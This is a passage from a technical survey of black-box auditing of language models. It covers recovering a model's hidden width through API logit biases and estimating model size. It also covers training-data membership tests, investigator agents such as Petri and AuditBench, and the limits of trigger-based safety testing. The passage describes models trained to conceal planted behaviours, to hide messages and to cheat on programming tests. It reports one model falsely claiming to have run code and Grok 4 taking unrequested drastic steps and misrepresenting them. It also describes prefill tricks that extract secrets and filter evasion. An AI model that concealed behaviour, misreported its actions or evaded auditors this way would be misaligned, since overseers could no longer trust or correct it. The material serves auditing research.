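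In the last step, the model multiplies these *h* activations by a matrix to produce a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The vocabulary is usually much larger than *h*. The original LLaMA models, for example, had vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192. The logits therefore cannot all vary independently, and an analyst can work out the width from how they vary together.

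Take a model with a width of two and a vocabulary of four tokens. The logit of token 1 is the first activation, *a*, and that of token 2 is the second, *b*. Token 3 gets *a* + *b*, and token 4 gets *a* − *b*. Three prompts produce the activations (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 5), which the analyst cannot see. The analyst sees these logits:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
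| Prompt A | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Prompt B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Prompt C | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

Row C is twice row A plus row B. Any further prompt will also produce a combination of rows A and B, so the table has only two independent rows. The number of independent rows is the table's rank, which here equals the hidden width. In general, the rank cannot exceed *h*, and with enough varied prompts it almost always reaches it.

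With a real model, the analyst collects slightly more than *h* rows. Rounding errors prevent any row from being an exact combination of the others, so the analyst computes the singular values and looks for a sudden drop. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models, and their estimate of *h* was off by at most one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small they found 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

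OpenAI's API did not return all the logits. It returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. The researchers added a large bias *B* to four tokens at a time, which lifted them into the top five next to the token that was already the most likely. If *y_i* is the reported log-probability of a lifted token and *y_R* that of the unbiased token, the difference between their original logits is

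*z_i* − *z_R* = *y_i* − *y_R* − *B*

Repeating this for other groups of four fills in the row. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers spent $1 to find that a model called ada has a width of 1,024 and $2 to find that one called babbage has a width of 2,048. They spent $200 and $800 to find the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI confirmed all the widths but asked the researchers not to publish those for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

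Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness and did publish an estimate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's width. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. Finlayson et al. guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the measured rank. Most known models of that width had about seven billion parameters, or weights. But the total could have been much higher if GPT-3.5 Turbo was a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network runs for each token.

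The pattern in the logits also provides evidence about how a model was updated. If the logits change but remain combinations of the same basic rows, the final layer is probably unchanged, and the developer may have edited a hidden prompt or retrained other layers. If the basic rows change too, the developer has probably retrained the whole model. An auditor can also use the basic rows as a signature to check which model an API is serving.

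### What the width attack assumes

An analyst can recover the width only if the model's final layer expands a short list of activations into a longer list of logits. Finlayson and colleagues point out that some architectures have no such layer. A model that writes one byte at a time, for instance, needs only about 256 logits. If its width were 4,096, the rank could not exceed 256, and the analyst would learn almost nothing about the width. The attack therefore lacks some of the generality that made black-box methods attractive, even though it requires no access to the model's internals.

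A developer can also fake the evidence of how a model was built. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, look as if it had a width of 1,024 by adding random values to its last layer. They chose values small enough to have little effect on the model's predictions.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to the attack. Removing log-probabilities slows the attack but does not stop it, because an analyst can still find a token's logit by raising the token's bias until the model outputs it. Removing the bias setting as well blocks every version that either group described. The leading models no longer return log-probabilities, so the faster version, which needs them, no longer works on those models.

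If an API still returns enough information, an analyst may be able to learn more from the shape that the logits form within the space of possible combinations, which *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) examines. In some architectures, this shape can reveal a narrow layer just before the last one, which the rank alone would miss.

### Patterns across longer texts

The width attack works on one token at a time. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked for a similar pattern in longer texts. In their table, each row is the beginning of a text, and each column is a continuation plus one possible next token. For example, a row might be "The recipe needs two eggs and", and a column "a cup of" followed by "milk". The entry is the log-probability of "milk" after "The recipe needs two eggs and a cup of", minus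 the average log-probability of all possible next tokens.

A model has low logit rank if a low-rank table closely approximates this one. The final layer does not guarantee this, because the continuations differ in length and content, yet the researchers found it in a wide range of open models. The *i*-th singular value was roughly proportional to 1/*i*^α, with α usually just above one half (0.536 for OLMo 7B, for example). The rank needed for a good approximation grows with the table when α is below one half, but stays fixed however large the table becomes when α is above it. In a small OLMo model before any training, α was only 0.374, so the pattern seems to come from training.

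An analyst can therefore approximate a model's answer to a prompt from its answers to other prompts. If the target prompt's row is close to a weighted sum of other rows, the analyst can combine the logits for those other prompts with the same weights and sample the next token from the result. Golowich and colleagues did this with prompts made of scrambled words. The 15-token continuations were closer to the model's own predictions than an earlier training checkpoint's were. An attacker might use this method to get past a filter that blocks harmful prompts. However, the researchers calculated the weights by querying the model with the target prompt, which the filter would block. They expect another model could supply the weights but did not test this.

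Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, proved that an algorithm can efficiently learn a close copy of any model whose logit rank is low enough. Real models do not yet meet the theorem's conditions, which require the approximation error to fall much faster as rank increases than it did in a one-billion-parameter OLMo model. In that model, the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/rank^0.1, so halving it would take a rank about a thousand times higher. A simplified version of the algorithm did learn from a very small model to write readable, if clumsy, children's stories.

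Unlike the width attack, this work assumes no particular architecture, since it treats a model only as a source of probabilities for token sequences. Its practical limit is that it needs the logits for all, or at least many, of the possible next tokens, which the leading APIs do not supply.

### Estimating size from what a model knows

Developers rarely disclose how many parameters their best models have. Analysts have often estimated the number from an API's speed and price, but both also depend on the provider's hardware and how it runs the model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses factual knowledge instead. A model can't work out the year an obscure museum opened the way it can work out a sum, so it must store the year. If there are 500 plausible years, this takes about nine bits. Experiments suggest that a model can store between two and four bits of facts per parameter.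 At two bits per parameter, a model would need at least 4.5 billion parameters to store a billion such years.

Nobody can count all the facts a model knows, so Li's estimate relies on calibration. The test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, including the founding years of institutions and the specialities of little-known computer scientists. Li put them to 93 open models with known sizes and fitted a straight line:

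accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters) + constant

Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points of accuracy. To estimate a closed model's size, Li measures its accuracy and reads the size off the line.

When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction, which Li acknowledges is wider than the intervals for estimates based on speed and price. Li estimated that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters (interval 1.5 to 15.1 trillion) and Claude Fable 5 has 3.5 trillion (1.1 to 11.2 trillion). Only two of the open models had more than about a trillion parameters, and the largest had 1.6 trillion, so the uncertainty in both estimates is greater than these intervals indicate.

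Five percentage points of accuracy correspond to a doubling in size, so small changes in accuracy greatly change the estimate. This is a serious problem when models refuse to answer. Taken literally, the results imply that Claude Opus shrank from 892 billion parameters in version 4.5 to 236 billion in version 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals and treats the estimates for such cautious models as lower bounds. The method can also overestimate size, and it put one 70-billion-parameter Nvidia model at about 490 billion.

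Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, measures how well models remember famous texts. The analyst submits fragments of works such as *Alice in Wonderland* and counts how often the model supplies the correct next word. Larger models generally do better. After testing many texts and fragment lengths, the analyst condenses the results into one number, *z*, and estimates the size as

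parameters = A × e^(B*z*)

where A and B come from 19 open models. Nikolić also compares models in pairs to decide which is larger, and uses the higher of the two resulting figures as a lower bound on size. For 16 open mixture-of-experts models, the true size was above the bound every time.

Both methods need only text, but they assume that size explains most of the difference between models. Nikolić notes that if developers varied the length of training much more than the size, *z* would measure training length instead. A model with a new architecture that stored facts more efficiently would look larger than it was, and so would a model behind a service that secretly searched the web. Both methods can be run on any model, but the calibration applies only to models like those used to produce it.

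*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a different kind of evidence, the time a model takes to produce its first token. Across 32 open models, its estimates of width were off by 23% on average. For models above three billion parameters, its estimates of depth and parameter count were within 53%. Timing is not part of the output, so using it goes slightly beyond black-box access as defined here. On a commercial service, timing would also vary with the hardware and the number of other customers.

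Wrong answers provide some evidence about a model's ancestry. Two unrelated models may both give the correct year a museum opened, but they are unlikely to give the same wrong year. Li measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answers about obscure facts. Matching errors were most common between models with shared weights and least common between models trained separately. Successive versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 shared fewer than 10% of these errors, which suggests that OpenAI retrained each one extensively.

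### Testing whether a text was in the training data

A publisher may want to know whether a developer trained a model on one particular article. Researchers call tests for this membership inference. Most start from the model's loss on the text, which is the average surprisal of its *T* tokens:

loss(*x*) = −(1/*T*) Σ_*t* ln p(*x_t* | *x*₁, …, *x*_*t*−1)

Training lowers a model's loss on the texts it learns from, so a low loss on a text is some evidence that the model trained on it. But predictable texts have a low loss even if the model never trained on them. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.5 on a routine weather forecast and 2.5 on an unusual poem, while a reference model that saw neither text has losses of 1.6 and 3.5. The poem is more likely to have been in the first model's training data, because the first model predicts the poem much better than the reference model does, but the forecast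 only slightly better.

The strongest tests train many reference models, some with the text and some without it, and compare how probable the observed loss is in each group:

Λ = P(loss | trained on *x*) / P(loss | not trained on *x*)

A ratio well above 1 is evidence that the text was in the training data. Training even one such reference model for a model the size of GPT-6 would be far too expensive for an outsider.

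These tests have performed poorly on language models' pretraining data. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried several on models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that they barely beat guessing in most settings. One reason is that a model is usually trained on each text only once or a few times, among a vast number of others. Hayes and colleagues (2025) trained many reference models to test one of the strongest methods on models with up to a billion parameters. Its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in realistic conditions, and many of its verdicts on individual texts varied with chance events during training.

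Some earlier results had looked much better because of a design flaw. Researchers had often taken the training texts from before a certain date and the other texts from after it, so a classifier could separate the two groups by looking for references to recent events. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed that such classifiers, which never query the model, beat the published membership tests on several standard datasets.

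Researchers are still working on sounder evaluations of membership tests. *CheckMIABench* (2026) is a benchmark for these tests on language models, and *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) is a controlled study of OLMo 2. OLMo's developers publish its training data, so researchers can check whether a test's result is correct.

Membership tests typically need log-probabilities, as Helm and colleagues note, which is a further difficulty for API customers. One alternative that needs only text is a multiple-choice quiz in which the model must pick the original passage from among several paraphrases. With four options, guessing would be right 25% of the time, but a model may pick the original more often simply because it is better written. The analyst therefore also needs to test similar passages written after the model was trained. If the model picks the original for 80 of 200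 suspect passages and 56 of 200 later ones, a gap that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. The dating problem still applies, since the later passages may differ in subject or style.

Pooling many texts helps when the question is about a whole archive. A test with an AUROC of only 0.55 is nearly useless for a single article. But if it were applied to 1,000 articles from the archive and 1,000 comparable ones that the developer could not have had, chance alone would produce a result that strong only about once in 10,000 tries. A newspaper might use unpublished drafts for the comparison if they resemble the published articles closely enough.

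The most convincing evidence from text alone that a model was trained on a particular source is a long, unusual passage from it that the model reproduces word for word. Even if a model could predict each token correctly half the time without having seen the passage, the chance of getting 50 in a row would be less than one in a quadrillion. The passage may still have reached the model through a quotation on another website, or through a search tool behind the API. Failure to reproduce the passage is very weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it, because models cannot reproduce most of the texts in their training data.

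## Searching for hidden behaviour, and how black-box tools compare with white-box tools

Most of the tests described so far start from a specific question, such as whether a relay has swapped the model or how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice. An auditor checking a new model before release often has no such question. The model may flatter its users, cheat on programming tasks or favour one country in discussions of foreign policy, and the auditor has to find out which of these it does, if any.

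### The search loop

An analyst who does not know what to look for can search in a loop:

1. Write many varied prompts, covering different topics, users and kinds of task.
2. Sample the model's answers and note anything odd.
3. Turn each oddity into a hypothesis specific enough to test, such as "the model recommends its own developer's products when users ask which software to buy".
4. Test the hypothesis on new prompts, and send the same prompts to an unmodified model.
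5. Drop or refine the hypothesis, repeat while the budget lasts, and report the hypotheses that survive, with transcripts.

The test needs new prompts because the analyst chose the hypothesis because it fitted the old ones. Even with new prompts, a few false hypotheses will pass by chance if the analyst tests many.

The unmodified model is the suspect model before the training that may have introduced the behaviour. Investigators need it as a baseline because every chatbot has habits. Suppose the suspect model recommends its developer's products in 18 of 100 new answers. If the unmodified model does so in 5 of 100, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. If it does so in 17 of 100, the habit was probably there before that training.

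Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model always have the unmodified version to compare it with. An outsider studying GPT-6 does not, and has to compare it with an earlier release or a competitor's model. If the two behave differently, the analyst still has to judge whether either model's behaviour is faulty.

### Investigator agents and Petri

An investigator agent is a language model that runs this loop on its own. It writes prompts, reads the answers, chooses what to try next and reports its tentative findings.

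Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, automates much of this work with separate auditor and judge models. The auditor receives a seed instruction describing a situation to test and acts it out with the target model over many turns. If one approach fails, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another. The judge then scores the transcript for behaviours such as deceiving the user or cooperating with misuse.

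Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) gives results for 181 seeds. Two auditor models each ran every seed once on each target, producing 362 transcripts per target, and three judge models scored each transcript. The researchers read the transcripts and found that Grok 4, an older xAI model, often took drastic steps that nobody had asked for and misrepresented them when questioned. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they do not estimate how often a model misbehaves in real use, because they depend on which seeds people have written.

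The target may also notice that the situation is staged. Anthropic rewrote many seeds and added a filter that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. With both changes, Claude models mentioned being tested less often, with a median drop of 47%. The changes also made the opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, and some models missed them. Dish, an add-on Anthropic released with Petri 3.0 in May 2026, runs the target with the system prompt and surrounding software it would have in real use.

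*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and that a nonprofit now develops it. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave Petri auditors different resources for examining coding agents, and reports that what the auditors elicit can depend on the context they receive.

### AuditBench

To measure how well an investigator agent works, researchers need models whose hidden behaviour they already know. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues published 56 such models in *AuditBench* (February 2026). They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, and had it play a fictional model called PRISM-4. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular settings. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who work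 at Anthropic, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its output when the context suggests that it is generating training data.

The researchers made four versions of each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of teaching the model to conceal it. To plant a behaviour by demonstration, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. To plant it by description, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

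Many of the resulting models confessed to their hidden behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further to conceal it. The lighter training used answers with the confessions edited out. The stronger version also used the original confessions as examples to avoid.

The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. In the basic configuration it could only chat, though it could set system prompts and hold long conversations. Each of the other 12 configurations added one tool. After generating 25,000 tokens, the agent had to list ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The agent investigated every model 16 times in each configuration, for a total of 11,648 runs.

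Three of the tools change how the agent samples from the target: prefill, raw text completion, and user-turn sampling, in which the target writes the user's next message instead of its own. The researchers also built a version of each in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at once and returns all the results.

| Tool added to plain chat | Access it needs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
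| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion with helper | Raw completion | 58.0% |
| User-turn sampling with helper | Raw completion | 53.2% |
| Prefill with helper | Prefill | 51.6% |
| The same three without helper | Raw completion or prefill | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | Ordinary chat | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Weights | 22.3% |

Two of the five white-box tools were kinds of steering. Honesty steering adds a pattern associated with honesty to the target's activations, and the other kind is based on prefills that draw out confessions. The remaining three tools were sparse autoencoders; the logit lens, which translates activations from a middle layer into likely next tokens; and activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. On models that had learned from documents and had the lighter concealment training,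 the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by about four percentage points.

White-box tools sometimes made a large difference. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. On one version of this model, plain chat revealed the behaviour in one of 16 runs, while sparse autoencoders revealed it in eight and activation oracles in 14. But two black-box methods, helper-written prefills and helper-written text completions, each revealed it in 15. For the model that favoured Anthropic's staff, no white-box tool helped. User-turn sampling with a helper succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with lighter concealment training, because the model often generated user turns in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic.

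These figures do not measure false alarms. A run counted as a success even if nine of the ten guesses were wrong, and every model had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark does not show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. Small differences between tools also mean little, since all the runs cover the same 14 behaviours.

### Why the training method mattered

Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the lighter concealment training, and in 82.6% with the stronger. Its overall average was 58.0%, so its success rate on models trained by demonstration must have been about 31%.

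The gap is probably because the tool reproduces the format of the training. A model trained on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4 will readily write another, which may name the behaviour. If the model was trained on example conversations instead, it has never seen the behaviour described, so the agent has to notice it in ordinary answers. The average success rate across all tools was 22.2% on models trained by demonstration with the stronger concealment training. Nine of the 12 added tools did worse than plain chat on these models, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

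Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which of these models best resembles a future commercial model with a hidden flaw. Real flaws seem more likely to come from examples and rewards than from thousands of documents describing them. If so, the low success rates on the models trained by demonstration better indicate how well a real audit would work.

### Why useful tools often did not help the agent

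Before running the agents, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Several tools did well on this check but did not help the agent find the behaviour. They call this the tool-to-agent gap, and the transcripts suggest three causes.

Agents often left a good tool unused or used it badly. They never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. When agents had prefill, they often supplied opening words that the target would probably have written anyway. The versions with a helper avoided both problems because the helper wrote many varied inputs from a single request.

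Other tools distracted the agents. Petri's standard seeds mostly concern dramatic situations such as sabotage, and agents that read its summaries asked many of their own questions about topics like self-preservation. They questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with plain chat. Petri did help with the model that defers to users even when they are wrong. Agents identified it in 41 of 64 runs with Petri, compared with 17 with plain chat. For the model that withholds information to protect animals, though, the number fell from 60 with plain chat to 37 with Petri. Honesty steering distracted agents in a different way, because the steered models often produced false confessions.

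Agents also failed to interpret good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. A stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 should make fewer such mistakes, which might change the ranking of the tools as well as the success rates.

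### What an API customer can use

The three best tools require prefill or raw completion, which the providers of the leading models have been withdrawing. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the plain-chat configuration as similar to what most APIs offer. The 35.5% result is therefore the relevant one for a customer studying Claude or GPT-6, while the 58.0% result applies mostly to developers, auditors with special access and people studying open-weight models. Some of Petri's seeds also need prefill, according to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026).

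A customer can still have a helper model write hundreds of ordinary chat prompts. Those prompts might explain much of the best tools' advantage, since prefill, raw completion and user-turn sampling were no better than plain chat without a helper. However, none of the 13 configurations paired a helper with plain chat alone. Petri came closest, but its standard seeds covered a narrow range of situations.

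### Secrets that a model will not state

If a model uses information that it denies having, its activations should contain some trace of it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three kinds of model. One gave hints about a secret word. Another followed encoded instructions in its prompt and refused to reveal them. The third behaved as though it knew the user's gender, for example when giving health advice, but denied knowing it.

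A small language model acted as auditor and had to guess the secret. When the questions were ordinary, it usually succeeded more often with added information from the logit lens or sparse autoencoders than with the question and answer alone. The same information from the original models generally did not help, so the useful signal came from the secret.

Black-box methods did better when the auditor tried to extract the secrets directly. Prefilling the model's answer with text such as "My secret is:" or having the model write the user's side of the conversation led to correct guesses more than 90% of the time for the encoded instructions and the user's gender. White-box tools helped less, perhaps because a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret. None of the methods worked well for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Prefilling worked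 better when the auditor asked for the word in another language.

An earlier draft reported much better white-box results for the secret word. The training data for that model contained only conversations about the word, which left an unrealistically strong trace in the activations. When Cywiński and colleagues mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, the advantage disappeared.

### A bias that the first input test missed

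A stronger case for internals comes from an audit of gender and racial bias. An auditor who wants to know whether a model treats men and women differently can change the stated gender in a loan application and compare the answers. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, instead remove gender from the text and change how strongly the model represents it internally. If *h* is the activation pattern for an application and *v* the direction in the activations associated with gender, the altered pattern is

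*h*′ = *h* − ρ*v̂* + λ*v*

where *v̂* is *v* scaled to length one and ρ is how far *h* already lies along that direction from a neutral point. Subtracting ρ*v̂* makes the application neutral, and λ then moves it towards the masculine end (−1) or the feminine end (+1). The auditor tries values of λ in steps of 0.2 and fits a straight line to the model's predictions. The slope of the line is the bias score.

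Changing the stated gender shifted Llama 3.1 8B's predicted probability of bad credit by 0.7 percentage points, while steering gave a slope of 5.1 points, to the disadvantage of men. In another task, models decided whether to convict a defendant from a short quotation. Switching the quotation between African American and mainstream white English changed the conviction rate of Saul-7B, a legal model, by less than three points, while steering along a direction associated with race gave a slope of nearly 20 points.

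The numbers in each pair are only roughly comparable. The first is a difference between two groups, and the second is the change per unit of λ, so it depends on how the researchers scaled *v*. Saul-7B's steering figure also fell from nearly 20 to 4.6 when the researchers built the vector from different texts. The input tests were even less consistent. When prompts explicitly described the defendant as black or white, Saul-7B convicted black defendants 15 points less often. This test and the dialect test may have measured different things, because a model could penalise a dialect and still favour people explicitly described as black.

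To check whether the hidden gender bias was real, Cyberey and colleagues ran another test using only inputs and outputs. They left out the applicant's stated gender and added first names, using American birth records to find how often parents gave each name to girls. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between the most masculine and most feminine names was 4.3 points, close to the steering result. The first test had missed the bias because it changed the wrong words, and the white-box method was useful here because it showed that something had been missed. A black-box auditor could have found the gap by trying names at the start, as bias auditors often do, but might not know which words to change for a less familiar concept.

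### An audit of clinical models by queries alone

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (November 2026) tested how well GPT-6 Astra could find flaws planted in non-generative models. Each model took 25 facts about a stroke patient and returned one number, the log-odds of death or of a poor outcome. For a probability *p*, the log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

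The researchers trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial and made three flawed copies of each. One kind of flaw lowered the log-odds by 1 for a particular group of patients, which turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27%. Another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, so that, for example, older patients were predicted to have a lower risk. The third added an abrupt jump at some age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which had flaws. It could run code that queried the model, and a typical audit took 16 minutes.

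GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs on flawed models. All three failures were on the same model, the one with the smallest reversal. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result amounts to 23 of 24 flaws found, with a 95% interval for the success rate of 80% to 99%. GPT-6 Astra also wrote a formula for each model that reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the model's predictions. The formulas were long, with a median of 128 terms.

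The study measured false alarms, which AuditBench does not. A program could check 1,089 of the reported problems against the model, and 60% failed the check. Most of those described something real but too small to pass, such as the small steps that decision trees naturally produce. But 15% of the checkable reports described something that the program could not find. Clean models received an average of 17.3 reported problems per run, compared with 10.0 for flawed models. When GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw, it almost always listed it first, so a reader with little time would usually have seen it.

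A script the researchers wrote for this task found all 24 flaws. It had an advantage because the researchers knew the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra had no such list, but its prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for. The study therefore does not show how well it would have done if it had needed to work out what kinds of flaw to expect.

In the much smaller white-box part of the study, Liu and Yang repeated the audits of two neural networks with the weights available. The formulas reproduced 95.1% of the variation, compared with 94.7% from queries alone. Neither network had a planted flaw, so the comparison is evidence about describing a model, not about finding its flaws. It is also weak evidence about chatbots, because these networks have 25 inputs and always give the same answer to the same input. An auditor can therefore vary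 one factor while holding the rest fixed, and can be fairly sure of covering the important combinations.

### Planted flaws and changing tools

All these comparisons depend on how the researchers planted the flaws. The secret-word model's first training set made white-box tools look too good, and careless training can also make them look too weak. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 19 small models with planted quirks. The more general knowledge a model kept during training, the better the logit lens revealed its quirk (correlation 0.76). Some training methods damaged the models' ordinary conversation without reducing the quirk, so researchers who checked only for the quirk would have missed the damage.

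AuditBench had a similar problem. Because of a mistake in the training data, some models given the stronger concealment training continued past the end of their answers and invented the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained those models and repeated every experiment.

The tools are also changing quickly. In April 2026, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reported a better version of honesty steering, which had been the least successful tool in AuditBench's results. On document-trained models, the agent succeeded in 83% to 91% of runs with the new version, compared with 35% to 39% with the old one. The new version did about as well as text completion with a helper.

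In the same month, a white-box method achieved the highest score on the benchmark as a whole. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained about 600 variants of Llama 3.3 70B with known behaviours, then trained a single set of extra weights that makes a variant describe its own behaviour. An agent using these weights succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best method. Both April results predate the corrected models, so their figures are not exactly comparable with those in the table, but they still show that the black-box lead in AuditBench depended on which tools were tested and when.

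AuditBench also gave the agent only one added tool at a time. An auditor with the weights can combine black-box and white-box tools, so a ranking of single tools is a poor argument for withholding the weights. A more useful experiment would compare an agent that has the best black-box tools with one that has the same tools plus white-box ones, and measure how many more behaviours the second agent finds.

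Few comparisons involve behaviour that nobody planted. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes one case in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes says it has run code when it has not. The paper's own test prompts did not trigger this behaviour, but a large automated prompt search by Chowdhury and colleagues had found prompts that did. That search found no prompts that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs.

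Kane and colleagues then trained the model briefly on examples of each behaviour, updating only a small share of the trainable weights. When they updated 5% of these weights, the model learned to fake running code 64% as well as when they updated all of them, and it did not learn the other two behaviours at all. A model seems to need less training to show a behaviour it already has.

The same method separated five models with planted behaviours from clean copies when ten kinds of prefill and role-play prompts could not. It could be useful for behaviour that appears only under narrow conditions. One example is the loyalty to one politician in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), which Petri and other black-box tools could not detect unless the auditor already knew the politician's name. But the method requires permission to fine-tune the model and control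 over which weights change. It also cannot replace the search for hidden behaviour, because the auditor must already suspect a behaviour to write examples of it.

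## What input-output testing cannot establish

When a search finds no hidden behaviour, either the model has none or the queries never triggered it. The transcripts look the same in both cases. Confidence limits such as the 3/*n* rule apply only to the kinds of input the analyst tested.

Tests can miss the conditions that matter even if nobody hides anything. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data include very little snow, but whose buyer drives it through snow on nearly every trip. Srivastava works out how wrong a tester can be in such a case.

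### Two models that agree on every test

Snow is the trigger in this example. Let ε be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, and δ the share of deployment inputs that do. Each answer has a loss between 0 (harmless) and 1 (as harmful as possible), and *L* is the amount by which the trigger raises the average loss. The tester draws *m* test inputs at random, sees only the model's answers, and estimates its average loss in deployment. However the tester calculates the estimate, there is a model for which the expected error is at least

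(δ*L*/4) × (1 − ε)^*m*

The proof compares a safe model and an unsafe model that give the same answers to every input without the trigger. The trigger changes only the unsafe model's answers.

1. The probability that *m* random test inputs all lack the trigger is (1 − ε)^*m*. When they do, the tester has no evidence that could tell the two models apart.
2. The models' average losses in deployment differ by δ*L*. An estimate below the midpoint is off by at least δ*L*/2 if the model is the unsafe one, and an estimate above it is off by at least δ*L*/2 if the model is the safe one.
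3. If a coin toss decides which model the tester gets, an estimate made without seeing the trigger falls on the wrong side of the midpoint half the time. Multiplying ½ by δ*L*/2 and by (1 − ε)^*m* gives the bound. This is an average over the two models, so the error must be at least that large for one of them.

Suppose the trigger appears in one in 10,000 test inputs but in every deployment input, and raises the loss from 0 to 1. The probability that 1,000 tests all miss the trigger is (1 − 0.0001)^1,000, or about 0.905, so the expected error is at least 0.226 on a scale from 0 to 1.

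The proof understates the error because it counts each wrong guess as only half the gap between the two models' losses. With these two models, a tester who wants to minimise the worst-case error has to report a loss of about 0.475 after a clean run, and will be off by about that much on average whichever model it was. Most testers would instead report a loss close to zero, which is correct for the safe model but misses almost all of the unsafe model's loss nine times in ten.

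More tests from the same source lower the bound to 0.092 after 10,000 tests and to 0.012 after 30,000, by which point the tests have a 95% chance of including the trigger. But the tester does not know ε, and so cannot tell whether 30,000 tests are enough.

### How far the theorems reach

The bound applies to testers who draw inputs at random from a fixed source. In the worked case, every deployment input contains the trigger, so testing the unsafe model on a single deployment input would reveal that it is unsafe. A tester who thought of snow could also test the car in snow.

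Srivastava's second theorem covers testers who choose each query based on earlier answers. The bound becomes (ε*L*/4) × (1 − *m*ε), which is 0.0000225 in the worked case, about 10,000 times smaller than before. The proof scatters the triggers at random among all possible inputs, so that no way of choosing queries is better than another. But then only one in 10,000 deployment inputs contains the trigger on average, the same rate as in the tests. A tester who always reported zero would be off by about 0.0001, an error too small to matter much for safety testing.

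A large gap reappears only if whoever supplies the deployment inputs knows where the triggers are. A third theorem covers this case by assuming that some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Someone with the key can then put a trigger into every deployment input, while a tester with realistic computing power has almost no chance of finding one. Cryptographers rely on such functions every day, but nobody has proved that they exist. The theorem also requires that the tester cannot run the function, even forwards. It therefore applies to a saboteur who controls the model's inputs after release, and has little relevance to inputs from ordinary customers or natural sources such as the weather.

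All three results concern the worst possible model, and Srivastava accepts that they do not show that normally trained models behave this way. The proofs assume that the safe and unsafe models behave identically whenever the trigger is absent, but real training often changes a model's behaviour on other inputs too. For example, Helm and colleagues' classifier detected political training data better than chance, even from answers to unrelated questions.

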